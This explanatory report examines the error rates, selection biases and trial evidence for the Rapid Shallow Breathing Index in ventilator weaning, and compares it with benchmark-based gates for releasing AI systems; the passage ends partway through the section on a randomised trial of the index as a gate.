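# What the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index shows about releasing AI systems on a single metric

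## What are the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index and an AI deployment gate?

The Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) is a number that intensive care staff use to predict whether a patient can manage without a ventilator, a machine that breathes for people who cannot breathe well enough alone. Staff divide the patient's breaths per minute by the average size of a breath in litres, and a result under 105 usually counts as a pass. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar decision when they ask whether a new system is fit for release, and they too can set a pass mark on a score. Both cases raise the question of whether a single number is enough to justify the decision.

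The index dates from 1991, and researchers have since checked its predictions against what happened to thousands of patients, which makes it a good case to reason from. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between this index and the release of AI systems, so the comparison is an argument to test here, and parts of it may be wrong.

### Coming off the ventilator

Doctors use a ventilator when a patient's own breathing no longer brings in enough oxygen or clears enough carbon dioxide. A tube through the mouth and into the windpipe usually carries the air. The MSD Manuals' *Overview of Mechanical Ventilation* lists more than 30 breaths a minute among the warning signs, along with oxygen levels that stay low despite gentler support, but advises doctors to judge the whole clinical situation rather than rely on simple numeric criteria.

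Once the original illness improves, staff have to decide when to take the patient off the ventilator. Waiting is harmful because the breathing muscles weaken, the tube can injure the upper airway, and the risk of pneumonia climbs steeply after the fifth day, according to Burns, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure or Adult Respiratory Distress Syndrome*. Boles, Bion and colleagues (2007), in *Weaning from mechanical ventilation*, a consensus statement for five medical societies, cite a study of brain-injured patients in which 12% died when the tube came out promptly and 27% when staff delayed. Some of that gap may exist because sicker patients waited longer. The statement also reports that almost half of the patients who pull out their own tube during this period do not need it back, which is harder to explain away.

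Stopping ventilation too soon is also dangerous. Burns and colleagues estimate that mortality rises roughly eight- to tenfold among patients who need the tube again. It is unclear how much of this rise the failed attempt causes, because the patients who fail are often the sickest to begin with. Boles and colleagues allow for both explanations. They mention one group in which 36% of patients died after a failed removal, but only one of the nine whose removal failed because of a blocked upper airway. Nine patients is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that the reason for the failure matters a good deal.

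Doctors call the process of moving the work of breathing back from the machine to the patient weaning. It usually runs through three steps.

The first is a readiness check, which staff repeat daily. They look for an improving illness, stable circulation with little or no drug support, adequate oxygen on modest ventilator settings, reasonable alertness, a working cough and not too much mucus. Boles and colleagues also list an RSBI under 105. They advise treating the items on their list as considerations rather than strict requirements, because many patients who miss one or more of them come off the ventilator successfully.

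The patient then has a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), a supervised test in which they breathe with little or no help, usually for 30 to 120 minutes. Staff watch for rapid breathing, a racing heart, falling oxygen, sweating and agitation. If the patient struggles, staff turn the support back up and try again later.

Extubation, the removal of the tube, is the last step. *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation* (Patel, 2026) treats it as a separate decision. A patient may breathe well enough but still be too drowsy to keep the airway clear. Extubation fails if the patient needs the ventilator again within a set time, often 48 to 72 hours.

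The order makes sense because a failed extubation can kill, while a failed SBT does relatively little harm, since the tube is still in place. Boles and colleagues consider a failed SBT less harmful than leaving a patient on the ventilator who could have come off. The first test should therefore be easy to do and miss few patients who are ready (a screening test). The second should be more demanding and stop those who are not ready (a confirmatory test). Burns and colleagues describe a trial of 300 patients in which a daily check followed by an SBT cut the median time on the ventilator from 6 days to 4.5.

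Some patients pass even the demanding test, the spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), and still fail afterwards. Boles and colleagues pooled six randomised studies with 2,486 patients, of whom 524 failed their first SBT. Of the 1,962 who passed, 252 (about one in eight) needed the tube again, although staff had just watched them breathe more or less on their own.

### The index and what it measures

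Yang and Tobin (1991), in *A prospective study of indexes predicting the outcome of trials of weaning*, proposed the index because the usual predictors were often wrong. One of those was minute ventilation, the total volume of air a patient moves in a minute. Their alternative was a ratio:

RSBI = f / V<sub>T</sub>

Here f is the number of breaths per minute and V<sub>T</sub>, the tidal volume, is the average volume of a breath in litres. They took each patient off the ventilator and measured both while the patient breathed room air for one minute. They chose the cut-off that best separated successes from failures in 36 patients, then tested it on another 64.

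A patient who breathes 24 times a minute at 0.4 litres a breath has an index of 24 / 0.4 = 60, which passes. A second patient who breathes 36 times a minute at 0.3 litres a breath has an index of 36 / 0.3 = 120, and staff who follow the cut-off would keep this patient on the ventilator.

Minute ventilation, the total volume breathed each minute, would have ranked these two patients the other way round. The second would seem to be doing better, moving 10.8 litres a minute to the first patient's 9.6. But part of every breath only fills the windpipe and its branches, where no gas exchange takes place. If that part is 0.15 litres (a round figure for illustration), the first patient gets 6.0 litres of useful air a minute and the second gets only 5.4, despite the extra work of taking 50% more breaths.

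Patients breathe rapidly and shallowly when the load on their breathing muscles exceeds what the muscles can carry, because they have to make up for smaller breaths by taking more of them. Stiff or waterlogged lungs and narrowed airways add to the load, while long illness and the ventilator itself reduce the muscles' capacity. *Determinants of weaning success in patients with prolonged mechanical ventilation* links repeated weaning failure to this imbalance, to heart trouble, or to both. Measurements of nerve signals are consistent with this. In *Neuroventilatory efficiency and extubation readiness in critically ill patients*, the patients who failed had a stronger drive to breathe than those who succeeded, but it moved air less effectively, partly because the muscles they used to inhale were weak.

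The index therefore detects one common cause of failure, but there are others. It does not measure cough, so it can miss patients who move air well but cannot clear their own mucus. Burns and colleagues report that among patients who had already passed an SBT, those whose abdominal muscles thickened little during a cough had a high risk of failure.

The index can miss heart failure for a different reason. When the ventilator stops pushing air in, more blood flows back to the heart, and the left side of the heart has to pump against a greater load. Boles and colleagues note that a hidden heart problem may become apparent only then. A reading from the first minute could easily come too early to detect it.

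Reduced consciousness is perhaps the most awkward case, because it can improve the score. A heavily sedated patient who takes 10 breaths a minute of 0.35 litres each has an index of about 29, better than the comfortable first patient's 60, but may be unable to protect their airway. The opposite error could occur when a frightened patient with strong lungs breathes fast for a minute and scores above 105.

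Professional support for the index has weakened. *AARC Clinical Practice Guideline* (Roberts, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024), written for American respiratory therapists, suggests that staff do not need it to decide whether a patient is ready for a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT). Even so, 61.5% of the protocols reported in *Comparison of Spontaneous Breathing Trials in Clinical Practice and Current Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a survey of 26 US institutions, still included it.

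### Two ways of being wrong

Any test that sorts patients into "pass" and "hold" can pass a patient who then fails (a false pass) or hold back a patient who would have succeeded (a false hold). The table uses invented figures to show both mistakes among 100 patients, 80 of whom would do well without the ventilator.

| Result | Would succeed (80) | Would fail (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (72) | 64 correct passes | 8 false passes |
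| Hold (28) | 16 false holds | 12 correct holds |

Sensitivity is the share of patients the test passes among those who would succeed, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share it holds back among those who would fail, here 12 of 20, or 60%. With an index like the RSBI, staff can trade one for the other by moving the cut-off. Raising it from 105 to 130 would let more patients pass, with fewer false holds and more false passes.

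Neither figure answers the question at the bedside, which is how likely this patient is to succeed now that the result is in. For that one also needs the pretest probability, the chance of success before anyone knows the result. In the table it is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies those odds:

- for a pass, sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.40 = 2
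- for a hold, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3

A pass raises the odds of success only from 4 to 1 (80%) to 8 to 1 (89%). A hold lowers them to 4 to 3 (57%), so most of the patients this test holds back would have succeeded (16 of the 28 in the table). In a group where only half would succeed, the same test gives a 67% chance of success after a pass and 25% after a hold, which makes a hold a fairly good reason to wait. Boles and colleagues point out that staff often measure these indices late, when most patients would already succeed.

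Throughout this report, a "positive" result means a prediction of success. Trivedi, Chaudhuri and colleagues use the same convention in *The Usefulness of the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index in Predicting Successful Extubation*. Grillo-Ardila, Triana-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of tests for assessing readiness for liberation from mechanical ventilation*, instead measure how well a test detects weaning failure, so a positive result means a prediction of failure. Their convention swaps sensitivity and specificity. The imaginary test above would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, even though every patient's result would be the same. Anyone who compares figures from the two kinds of study without converting them may see a disagreement that doesn't exist.

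### Gates for AI systems

A deployment gate is a condition that an AI system must meet before its developer releases it, gives more people access to it or develops it further. The condition may be based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It will release the assistant only if at least 95% of its answers to 1,000 test questions count as safe under the scoring rule. The company must also define success after release before anyone can judge whether the gate was right, as doctors do when they count the hours without a ventilator. It might define success as six months of public use without having to withdraw the assistant over harmful advice.

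A false pass is then an assistant that scores 97%, is released, and recommends dangerous doses because people describe their symptoms in ways the test questions never did. As with the patient who has good lungs but no cough, the score was accurate for what it measured, but the problem was something it didn't measure. A false hold is an assistant that scores 93% because the scoring rule marks down cautious answers that any pharmacist would accept. The company shelves it, and the people it would have helped go without it.

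Some gates instead hold a system back when its score is too high. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help someone break into computer networks, and require stronger safeguards above a certain level of ability. A low number is also a pass on the RSBI. A false pass is still a model that does harm after release, in this case through an ability its low score didn't reflect, and a false hold is one that scores high but would have done no harm.

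False holds are harder to notice than false passes, both in hospitals and in companies. After a false pass, the patient is back on the ventilator within days, or users complain about the AI system. If staff hold a patient back by mistake, the patient stays on the ventilator and appears to need it, unless an accident, such as the patient pulling out the tube, shows otherwise. An unreleased AI system has no obvious equivalent of that accident, so a developer could run a gate for years knowing roughly how many bad systems it lets through but having almost no idea how many good ones it stops.

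The two-by-two table applies to AI systems as well as patients, because it fits any pass-or-fail test whose results can be checked against an outcome. But the RSBI's error rates, such as how often it misses a weak cough, are not evidence of how often a given benchmark misses a dangerous model. Estimating that requires evidence from AI systems themselves.

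## How many patients does the index misclassify?

In a typical study population, the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) misclassifies about one patient in four. It misclassified a smaller share in the study that introduced it. Most of the difference is in false holds, which are patients the index holds back who would have succeeded. Later research suggests that these are far more common than the first results implied.

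### The first test, on 64 patients

In *A prospective study of indexes predicting the outcome of trials of weaning*, Yang and Tobin tested their cut-off on 64 patients and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 64%. The index passed nearly all the patients whose weaning succeeded, but also more than a third of those whose weaning failed.

Wiki Journal Club's *Yang-Tobin Study*, a summary written for doctors, adds that 78% of patients with a passing score succeeded and 95% of those with a failing score failed. All four percentages fit a group of 36 patients who succeeded, 35 of whom had passing scores, and 28 who failed, 18 of whom had failing scores. That makes ten patients wrongly passed and one wrongly held back, or 11 mistakes in 64 patients (17%).

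In this study, unlike many later ones, the doctors who decided when to start weaning did not know the cut-offs, so they could not keep a patient on the ventilator because of a poor score. But the patients all came from one centre, none were surgical, and their doctors already considered them ready to try. The definition of failure was also broad. Success meant breathing unaided for at least 24 hours, while a patient could fail because blood carbon dioxide rose too far, even without needing the tube again.

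The numbers are small, too. A 97% sensitivity that depends on one false hold would have been 92% with two more. By a standard calculation, 35 out of 36 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 86% to over 99%, and 18 out of 28 with a true specificity from about 46% to 79%. (These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the usual way to express how far chance alone could have shifted a result.)

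Yang and Tobin drew a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to judge the index across all possible cut-offs. The curve starts at a cut-off so low that nobody passes, and the cut-off rises along it. Each point's height is the share of eventual successes who pass, and its distance to the right is the share of eventual failures who pass. The cut-off of 105 gives a point 0.97 up and 0.36 across.

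The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect index would pass every success before any failure, so its curve would go straight up the left-hand side and the area would be 1. A coin toss gives a diagonal line and an area of 0.5. The area was 0.89 for the RSBI. For minute ventilation, the older measure that can make a struggling patient look strong, it was 0.40, slightly worse than a coin toss.

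An area under the ROC curve of 0.89 makes the index sound better than it is at the bedside, because it measures how well the index ranks pairs of patients, while staff have to decide about one patient at a time. At the cut-off its inventors chose, the index predicted success for ten of the 28 patients who failed weaning.

### What 48 studies found

Trivedi and colleagues combined 48 studies with 10,946 patients in a meta-analysis. They found that a cut-off of 105 had a sensitivity of 83% (confidence interval 78% to 87%) and a specificity of 58% (confidence interval 49% to 66%). They describe this as "moderate sensitivity and poor specificity" for a test used alone, and rate their certainty in both figures as moderate.

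The fall in specificity from 64% to 58% is well within the uncertainty of an estimate based on 28 patients. The fall in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance. In 1991 the index wrongly predicted failure for one of the 36 patients who succeeded, and in the pooled studies it did so for about one in six.

They found that studies with cut-offs below 80 had much the same sensitivity and specificity as studies with cut-offs between 80 and 105. Within a single group of patients, a stricter cut-off normally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. But the studies had different patients and methods, and differences in who took the test, which can bias both rates, could easily hide the effect of the cut-off. A hospital that lowered its own cut-off from 105 to 80 should still expect more false holds.

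Burns and colleagues repeat the 83% and 58% in their 2026 review, and add that neither the timing of the measurement nor the amount of ventilator support during it changed the specificity. The review is not independent confirmation of the meta-analysis, because Dipayan Chaudhuri co-wrote both.

### The same figures applied to 1,000 patients

Suppose staff measure the index in 1,000 patients, of whom 710 would succeed without the ventilator and 290 would fail. (The median failure rate in a large set of RSBI studies is 29%.) The middle column below shows the results using the sensitivity and specificity from Trivedi and colleagues. The right-hand column applies the same two rates to a sicker group, in which only 300 would succeed.

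| | 710 of 1,000 would succeed | 300 of 1,000 would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 589 | 249 |
| False passes | 122 | 294 |
| False holds | 121 | 51 |
| Correct holds | 168 | 406 |
| Chance of success after a pass | 83% | 46% |
| Chance of success after a hold | 42% | 11% |

In the first group, the index misclassifies 243 patients, split almost evenly between false passes and false holds. Patients who pass still have about a 17% risk of failure, compared with 29% before the test. A hold is even less reliable, because 42% of the patients held would have succeeded.

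If staff passed everyone without a test, they would be wrong about 290 patients, only 47 more than with the index. Using the index prevents 168 failures but holds back 121 patients who were ready, so it mainly exchanges one kind of error for another. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a failure is than an unnecessary wait. If a pass leads straight to removing the tube, preventing 168 failures may well justify the delays. If it leads only to a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), many of those failures would have shown up during the trial and done much less damage.

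The 1991 rates, applied to the same 1,000 patients, give 104 false passes, which is close to the 122 in the table. But they give only 21 false holds, just over a sixth of the number in the table. At those rates, only 10% of the patients held back would have succeeded, instead of 42%. A doctor who learned from the original paper that a score above 105 is close to conclusive would be relying on the part of the result that has held up worst.

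Within the confidence intervals that Trivedi and colleagues report, these counts could range from 92 to 156 for false holds and from 99 to 148 for false passes. Even at the lowest counts, the index would misclassify almost a fifth of the patients.

With the same index in the sicker group, a patient who passes is now more likely to fail than to succeed. A hold has become fairly reliable, since only 11% of the patients held back would have managed. The total number of mistakes rises to 345, more than the 300 that staff would make by holding everyone. Nobody would recommend holding everyone, because it would leave all 300 ready patients on the ventilator, whereas the index identifies 249 of them. A simple count of errors therefore reveals little about whether a test is useful.

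The shift comes entirely from the pretest probability, since the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 2 (0.83 / 0.42) in both groups. Burns and colleagues mention a lower figure, 1.49, which experts quoted in connection with an early guideline. Doubling the odds of success matters most for patients with an intermediate chance. It makes little difference to those who were already likely to succeed, and those who were very unlikely to succeed remain unlikely to. Trivedi and colleagues accordingly suggest that future research look at using the index to decide which patients with an intermediate chance of passing an SBT should have one.

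### A larger pooling whose figures do not fit together

A more recent meta-analysis with more patients appears to contradict these results. It pooled 79 studies with 13,170 patients and found that the RSBI had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 68%. Grillo-Ardila and colleagues cite these figures in their January 2026 overview, which compares many tests of readiness.

The 60% probably describes the patients who succeeded, as the 83% from Trivedi and colleagues does. Its confidence interval, 59% to 61%, is narrower than the interval for the 68%, which is 66% to 70%. Larger groups usually give narrower intervals, and far more patients succeed than fail. This reading is uncertain because the overview is about detecting failure, so the 60% would normally be the share of failing patients whom the index holds back.

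A more serious problem is that the published figures cannot all describe the same test. Rates of 60% and 68% imply a negative likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.68 = 0.59, but the overview reports 0.31 (interval 0.26 to 0.36). They also imply a diagnostic odds ratio of 3.2, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, but the reported value is 9.23 (interval 7.06 to 12.08). Both calculations work the same way whether "positive" means success or failure, so a mix-up between the two conventions cannot explain the gaps. The rates from Trivedi and colleagues imply an odds ratio of 6.7, which is much closer to the 5.91 they report (interval 4.09 to 8.52).

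The likely cause is that someone averaged each measure separately. Zamora, Abraira and colleagues (2006), in *Meta-DiSc*, describe a free program that can pool results this way, and warn that simple averaging suits only studies that are reasonably alike. The RSBI studies were not, since their cut-offs ranged from 44 to 130.

An invented example shows how the mismatch arises. Suppose one study uses a strict cut-off and finds a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 96%, while another of the same size uses a lax cut-off and finds 90% and 40%. The averages are 60% and 68%, which imply a negative likelihood ratio of 0.59. But the average of the studies' own ratios, 0.73 and 0.25, is 0.49 (or 0.43 if one averages their logarithms, as is usual for ratios). Each average is calculated correctly, but together they don't match the results of either study.

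Plana, Arevalo-Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-DiSc 2.0*, advise against pooling sensitivity and specificity separately in most cases, because doing so ignores the link between them. The newer version of their program estimates the two together and calculates the likelihood ratios from the result, so the ratios are consistent with the rates. For instance, their reanalysis of one older review gave a sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 75% and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.46, which matches those rates, allowing for rounding.

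Grillo-Ardila and colleagues rate the 79-study review at high risk of bias in how it combined its data. They gave this rating to reviews that used unsuitable methods or did not check whether unpublished results were missing. They warn that methods which ignore the link between sensitivity and specificity can make a test look more accurate than it is. They also grade the RSBI evidence as "very low" quality, the lowest of four grades, which they define as "We are very uncertain about the estimate".

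Still, the review may agree with Trivedi and colleagues better than its headline figures suggest. Its reported likelihood ratios, 2.17 and 0.31, together imply a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 63%, close to the 83% and 58% in Trivedi and colleagues. The review's 60% stands out. Its interval is about as narrow as one would expect if all 13,170 patients had taken part in a single study, which suggests that the review pooled them that way, letting a few large studies dominate the result. This is a reconstruction from published summaries, and the two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

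If the 60% and 68% figures were correct, a pass would be about as reliable as before. In the group where 710 of 1,000 would succeed, about 18% of the patients who passed would fail, compared with 17% on the figures from Trivedi and colleagues. But false holds would rise from 121 to 284, and most of the patients the index held back would have been ready to breathe without the ventilator.

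## Why do studies of the same index disagree?

Individual studies of the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) disagree far more than the pooled averages suggest. *Variable performance of weaning-predictor tests* (Tobin and Jubran, 2006) lists 29 studies, with sensitivities from 35% to 100% and specificities from 0% to 89%. Much of the spread in specificity probably comes from differences in which patients were studied and how far along they were in weaning. How staff took the reading also matters. Neither the differences between patients nor the way readings were taken explains very well why the index wrongly holds back so many more patients than it did in 1991.

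### Two readings of the same evidence

The dispute began with guidelines from a task force of the American College of Chest Physicians, which relied on the review *Predicting Success in Weaning From Mechanical Ventilation* (Meade, Guyatt and colleagues, 2001). The review examined 65 observational studies of weaning predictors and concluded that none had more than modest accuracy. In trials of unassisted breathing, a passing RSBI or breathing rate at best slightly more than doubled the odds of success (a pooled likelihood ratio of 2.23). A failing result was more informative, with likelihood ratios between 0.09 and 0.23.

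Meade and colleagues thought the tests did so poorly because doctors had probably already considered the results when they chose patients for weaning trials. If a doctor never attempts weaning in patients who breathe fast and shallowly, the remaining patients will have similar scores, and the score can no longer separate those who will succeed from those who will fail. Cook, Meade and Guyatt (2000), in *Criteria for Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation*, a longer review for a US government agency, found that in most studies the people making the weaning decisions knew the test results. Across ten studies of extubation, the RSBI's likelihood ratio for a pass ranged from 0.84, at which a pass slightly lowers the odds of success, to 4.67.

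The task force advised doctors to skip the predictors and go straight to a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT). Martin Tobin had introduced the index with Yang in 1991. He and Amal Jubran replied that researchers had been testing it on the wrong patients. Both sides agreed that doctors' choices had shaped the results, but they disagreed about whether that counted against the index.

### How selection changes the error rates

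Tobin and Jubran blamed the disagreement on two kinds of bias. Spectrum bias arises when researchers test an index on a group with more or fewer sick patients than the group its inventors used. Test-referral bias arises when a test's result influences which patients get the later test used to check it.

Weaning studies are prone to both because patients have to pass one test to reach the next. Researchers who judge the index by whether extubation succeeds can count only the patients who were extubated, which leaves out everyone who failed the SBT.

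Suppose staff measure the index in 200 patients, of whom 100 would succeed if the tube came out and 100 would fail. Suppose also that the index passes 85 of those who would succeed and 40 of those who would fail.

All 200 then have an SBT, and staff remove the tube only from those who pass. The SBT stops 70 of the 100 who would fail, including 50 of the 60 with a high index, because both tests detect rapid, shallow breathing. It also wrongly stops 15 patients who would have succeeded, ten of them with a high index. That leaves 115 patients for a study of extubation.

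| | All patients (200) | Patients who got through the SBT (115) |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed, index passes | 85 | 80 |
| Would succeed, index holds | 15 | 5 |
| Would fail, index passes | 40 | 20 |
| Would fail, index holds | 60 | 10 |
| Share who would succeed | 50% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 94% |
| Specificity | 60% | 33% |

Although each patient's reading and the cut-off are unchanged, specificity has almost halved because the SBT has already removed most of the failures that the index could detect. The remaining patients who fail tend to do so for reasons the index can't detect, such as a weak cough. The likelihood ratio for a pass drops from 2.1 to 1.4.

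This happens only because the two tests tend to flag the same patients. If the SBT had stopped the same share of high scorers as low scorers, both among patients who would have succeeded and among those who would have failed, sensitivity and specificity would have stayed the same. The rise in sensitivity also requires the SBT to stop some patients who would have succeeded. If it had stopped only patients who would have failed, sensitivity would still be 85%.

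The effect is strongest when a hospital uses the index itself to choose which patients to extubate. *Should anthropometric differences be considered when calculating the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index* (Baptistella, de Carvalho and Nunes, 2025) covers 308 extubated patients at a hospital whose protocol required an index under 105. Every patient in the study had therefore already met that cut-off, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%, no matter how many failed extubations it had prevented by keeping other patients on the ventilator.

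### Does selection explain the disagreement?

Tobin and Jubran found signs of both biases. In the 15 later studies that reported readings, the index averaged 77.4, compared with 89.1 in 1991, which suggests the later patients were less sick. Between 45% and 98% of patients succeeded, depending on the study, and in more than half of the studies at least 75% did. Mean specificity was 52%, down from 64% in 1991.

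To test whether the original error rates could still be right, they assumed those rates and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what each study should have found, given its success rate. For instance, if half the patients in a study would succeed, 73% of those who pass should succeed and 96% of those held back should fail. If 90% would succeed, those figures become 96% and 70%.

In the studies the task force had used, the reported values tracked these predictions closely, with correlations of 0.86 for success after a pass and 0.82 for failure after a hold (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Across all 29 studies, the correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.66. Tobin and Jubran concluded that differences in pretest probability explained much of the disagreement.

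The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because passing patients by coin toss would also produce strong ones. The success rate among patients passed at random would match that of the whole group, perhaps 50% in one study and 90% in another. Those rates would rise and fall with the predictions even though a coin toss uses no information about the patients.

A correlation can also be high when the values are far apart. In one group of 51 patients in the table, the 1991 rates predict that 89% of the patients the index would have held back would fail, but only 22% did. Test-referral bias is a poor explanation for the gap, because the doctors in that study did not see the index and a failed SBT counted as a failure. The index would have held back only two of the 14 patients who failed. Allowing for chance, the true specificity could be about 4% to 40%, which is entirely below the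 range for the 1991 result (46% to 79%).

The argument is also somewhat inconsistent, because if selection lowered the specificity, the 1991 specificity should not predict the later results. If it does, there is much less difference for selection to explain.

The table supports Tobin and Jubran better than the correlations do. It includes seven adult studies that looked only at extubation and used cut-offs of 100 or 105. Their specificities ranged from 0% to 57%, with a median of 18%. Another 13 adult studies published after 1991 used similar cut-offs but counted a failed SBT as a failure, and 12 of them had a specificity above 18%. We would expect this pattern if the SBT removes the failures that the index is good at detecting. Some of the figures are based on very few failures, though. The 0% comes from a study of 163 patients, of whom only about three failed.

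The fall in average sensitivity from 97% to 87% is harder to explain. Test-referral bias should raise sensitivity, and less sick patients should have lower readings and therefore fewer false holds. Tobin and Jubran point out that 97% left little room for a rise, but that does not explain a fall. Luck in the first study may be part of the explanation, because its sensitivity was calculated from only 36 patients.

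Tobin co-invented the index, so he had an interest in defending it. But he and Jubran printed the figures for every study, so readers can check their argument and find the cases that don't fit.

Tobin and Jubran's explanation of the low specificities is probably partly right, but it doesn't make those figures wrong. A doctor who has already judged a patient ready needs to know how the index performs in such patients, and it performs poorly in them. Tobin and Jubran would rather staff used it earlier, when success is still unlikely. None of their 29 studies had a success rate below 45%, so they had no direct evidence of how well it works at that stage.

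### How the reading depends on the measurement

Yang and Tobin took their measurements while patients breathed without any help from the ventilator. *Prospective assessment of the ability of rapid shallow breathing index* (Besch, Revelly and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff now usually read the index off the ventilator's screen during pressure support, in which the machine adds a push of air to each breath the patient takes.

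Even a little help can change the index a lot. If M is the total volume a patient breathes each minute, the number of breaths is M divided by the size of each breath, so

RSBI = f / V<sub>T</sub> = M / V<sub>T</sub>²

A patient who moves 10 litres of air a minute in breaths of 0.30 litres has an index of 111. If ventilator support makes each breath a fifth larger and the total per minute stays the same, the index falls to 77. The patient now passes, although their lungs and muscles are no better.

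*Chest wall mechanics during pressure support ventilation* reports this pattern in real patients. The researchers raised support in steps from 5 to 25 cmH<sub>2</sub>O (centimetres of water, a unit of pressure). Patients took fewer, larger breaths, but the total volume they breathed per minute did not change. Most had an index above 100 at the lowest setting, and the index fell steadily as support increased.

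A small constant pressure in the airway also lowers the index. *Variation in the rapid shallow breathing index associated with common measurement techniques* (2009) compares readings from 60 patients under two conditions. With a constant pressure of 5 cmH<sub>2</sub>O, the median was 71, and three quarters of the patients scored 88 or less. On a T-piece, which supplies oxygen without pressure, the median was 90, and a quarter scored 137 or more. Readings did not differ significantly by time of day, or between the ventilator and a separate spirometer, which measures the volume of each breath.

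Rittayamai, Ratchaneewong and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of rapid shallow breathing index displayed by the ventilator*, did find a difference between screen and spirometer readings taken at the same time. In 47 patients, the median was 66 on the spirometer and 79 on the screen, even after they averaged five screen readings over a minute. The gap varied widely between patients. By their estimates, a screen reading of 100 could correspond to a spirometer reading from about 23 to 142. They tested only one ventilator model, so others may be more or less accurate.

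The formula doesn't adjust for body size, which affects the result. Baptistella and colleagues compare two people who both take 34 breaths a minute, with breaths of the same size relative to their predicted body weight. The person who is 155 cm tall has an index of 108 and fails, while the person who is 185 cm tall has an index of 71 and passes. In their 308 patients, the area under the ROC curve was 0.71 for people of roughly average height and 0.61 for the rest. This comparison is less convincing than the calculated example because there were only 28 failures in total.

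Women are shorter on average, and in *Influence of Gender and Endotracheal-Tube Size on Preextubation Breathing Pattern* (Epstein and Ciubotaru, 1996), their index was higher than men's. Among 218 patients extubated after a weaning trial, it averaged 79 in women and 56 in men, mainly because the women took smaller breaths. But the women did not fail extubation more often (11 of 82, compared with 23 of 136 men).

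Among the patients who succeeded, 16 of 71 women scored 100 or more, but only 5 of 113 men did. A cut-off of 100 would therefore have had a sensitivity of 77% for women and 96% for men. Later studies with more women or smaller patients would probably find more false holds, which might account for some of the fall in sensitivity since 1991.

Narrower breathing tubes are also associated with higher readings. In women, Epstein and Ciubotaru found an average of 86 with tubes of 7 mm or less and 68 with wider ones. *Endotracheal Tube Size Affects Weaning Predictors* (Pierson, 2010) describes a study of patients who were about to have their tubes removed, in which most of those with smaller tubes would not have met the usual criteria. The tube may not be the only cause, because those with smaller tubes still breathed faster 15 minutes after it came out, according to Relias Media's text of the commentary.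 The study had only 20 patients, and those with narrow tubes may have been smaller people.

One response is to set different cut-offs for different groups. *A rapid shallow breathing index threshold of 85 best predicts extubation success* proposes 85 for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, who were ventilated for high carbon dioxide. In 90 such patients, that cut-off had a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 90.4%, far better than usual.

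There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off and measured its accuracy in the same patients, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. They also took the reading two hours into an SBT, by which time patients in difficulty have had much longer to show it than in the first minute. Finally, the reported likelihood ratios, 5.48 for a pass and 0.25 for a hold, do not match the reported rates, which imply about 10 and 0.05.

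### Why the pooled figures hardly move

Trivedi and colleagues found similar accuracy in their 48 studies whatever the level of support or the timing of the measurement. This is surprising, because conditions that change the reading this much should also change its accuracy.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose support lowered every patient's index by 20 points. The patients would stay in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve would not change, but a cut-off of 105 would now pass everyone who would have scored below 125 without it. This should lead to fewer false holds and more false passes, which might be easy to see within one hospital.

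Differences between hospitals could hide the effect of how staff take the reading in pooled figures, just as they could hide the effect of a stricter cut-off. The pooled figures are also averages, while for an individual patient whose index is 111 without ventilator support and 77 with it, the decision depends on how staff take the reading.

Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on which patients staff test, how they measure the index, and how they define failure. A hospital that reads the index off a screen during pressure support, in patients who have already passed an SBT, is in effect using a different test from the one Yang and Tobin studied. To learn that test's error rates, the hospital would have to record the index in its own patients without acting on it and track what happens to them.

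## Does using the index as a gate help patients?

Using the index as a gate probably doesn't help patients. Some hospitals let a patient start a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT) only if the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index is under 105. In a randomised trial, this rule delayed weaning without making patients detectably safer. The index might instead help by prompting doctors to try an SBT earlier than they had planned, but there is little direct evidence on that.

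A test's error rates measure how often its score agrees with what happens later, but whether acting on the score helps patients also depends on what staff would have done without it. Even an accurate test is of little use if the next step in care would have easily revealed the same thing. A mediocre test can still be useful when it gets a doctor to act two days sooner. To find out whether the rule helps, researchers have to treat some patients with it and others without it, then compare the outcomes.

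### A trial with and without the gate

Tanios, Nevins and colleagues (2006), in *A randomized, controlled trial of the role of weaning predictors in clinical decision making*, tested the index as a gate with 304 intensive care patients in three teaching hospitals. Every day, staff measured each patient's RSBI and checked their oxygen levels, circulation, mental state, cough and mucus. For 153 patients, staff started a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT) only if the RSBI met the threshold of 105. For the other 151, staff recorded the index but did not use it. The SBT lasted two hours in both groups, and patients who passed could have the breathing tube removed.

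Median weaning time was 3.0 days with the gate and 2.0 days without it. The researchers found no difference in failed extubations, deaths in hospital, unplanned removals of the tube or tracheostomies (openings made in the neck, often for longer-term ventilation). They concluded that doctors should not use the index routinely in weaning decisions.

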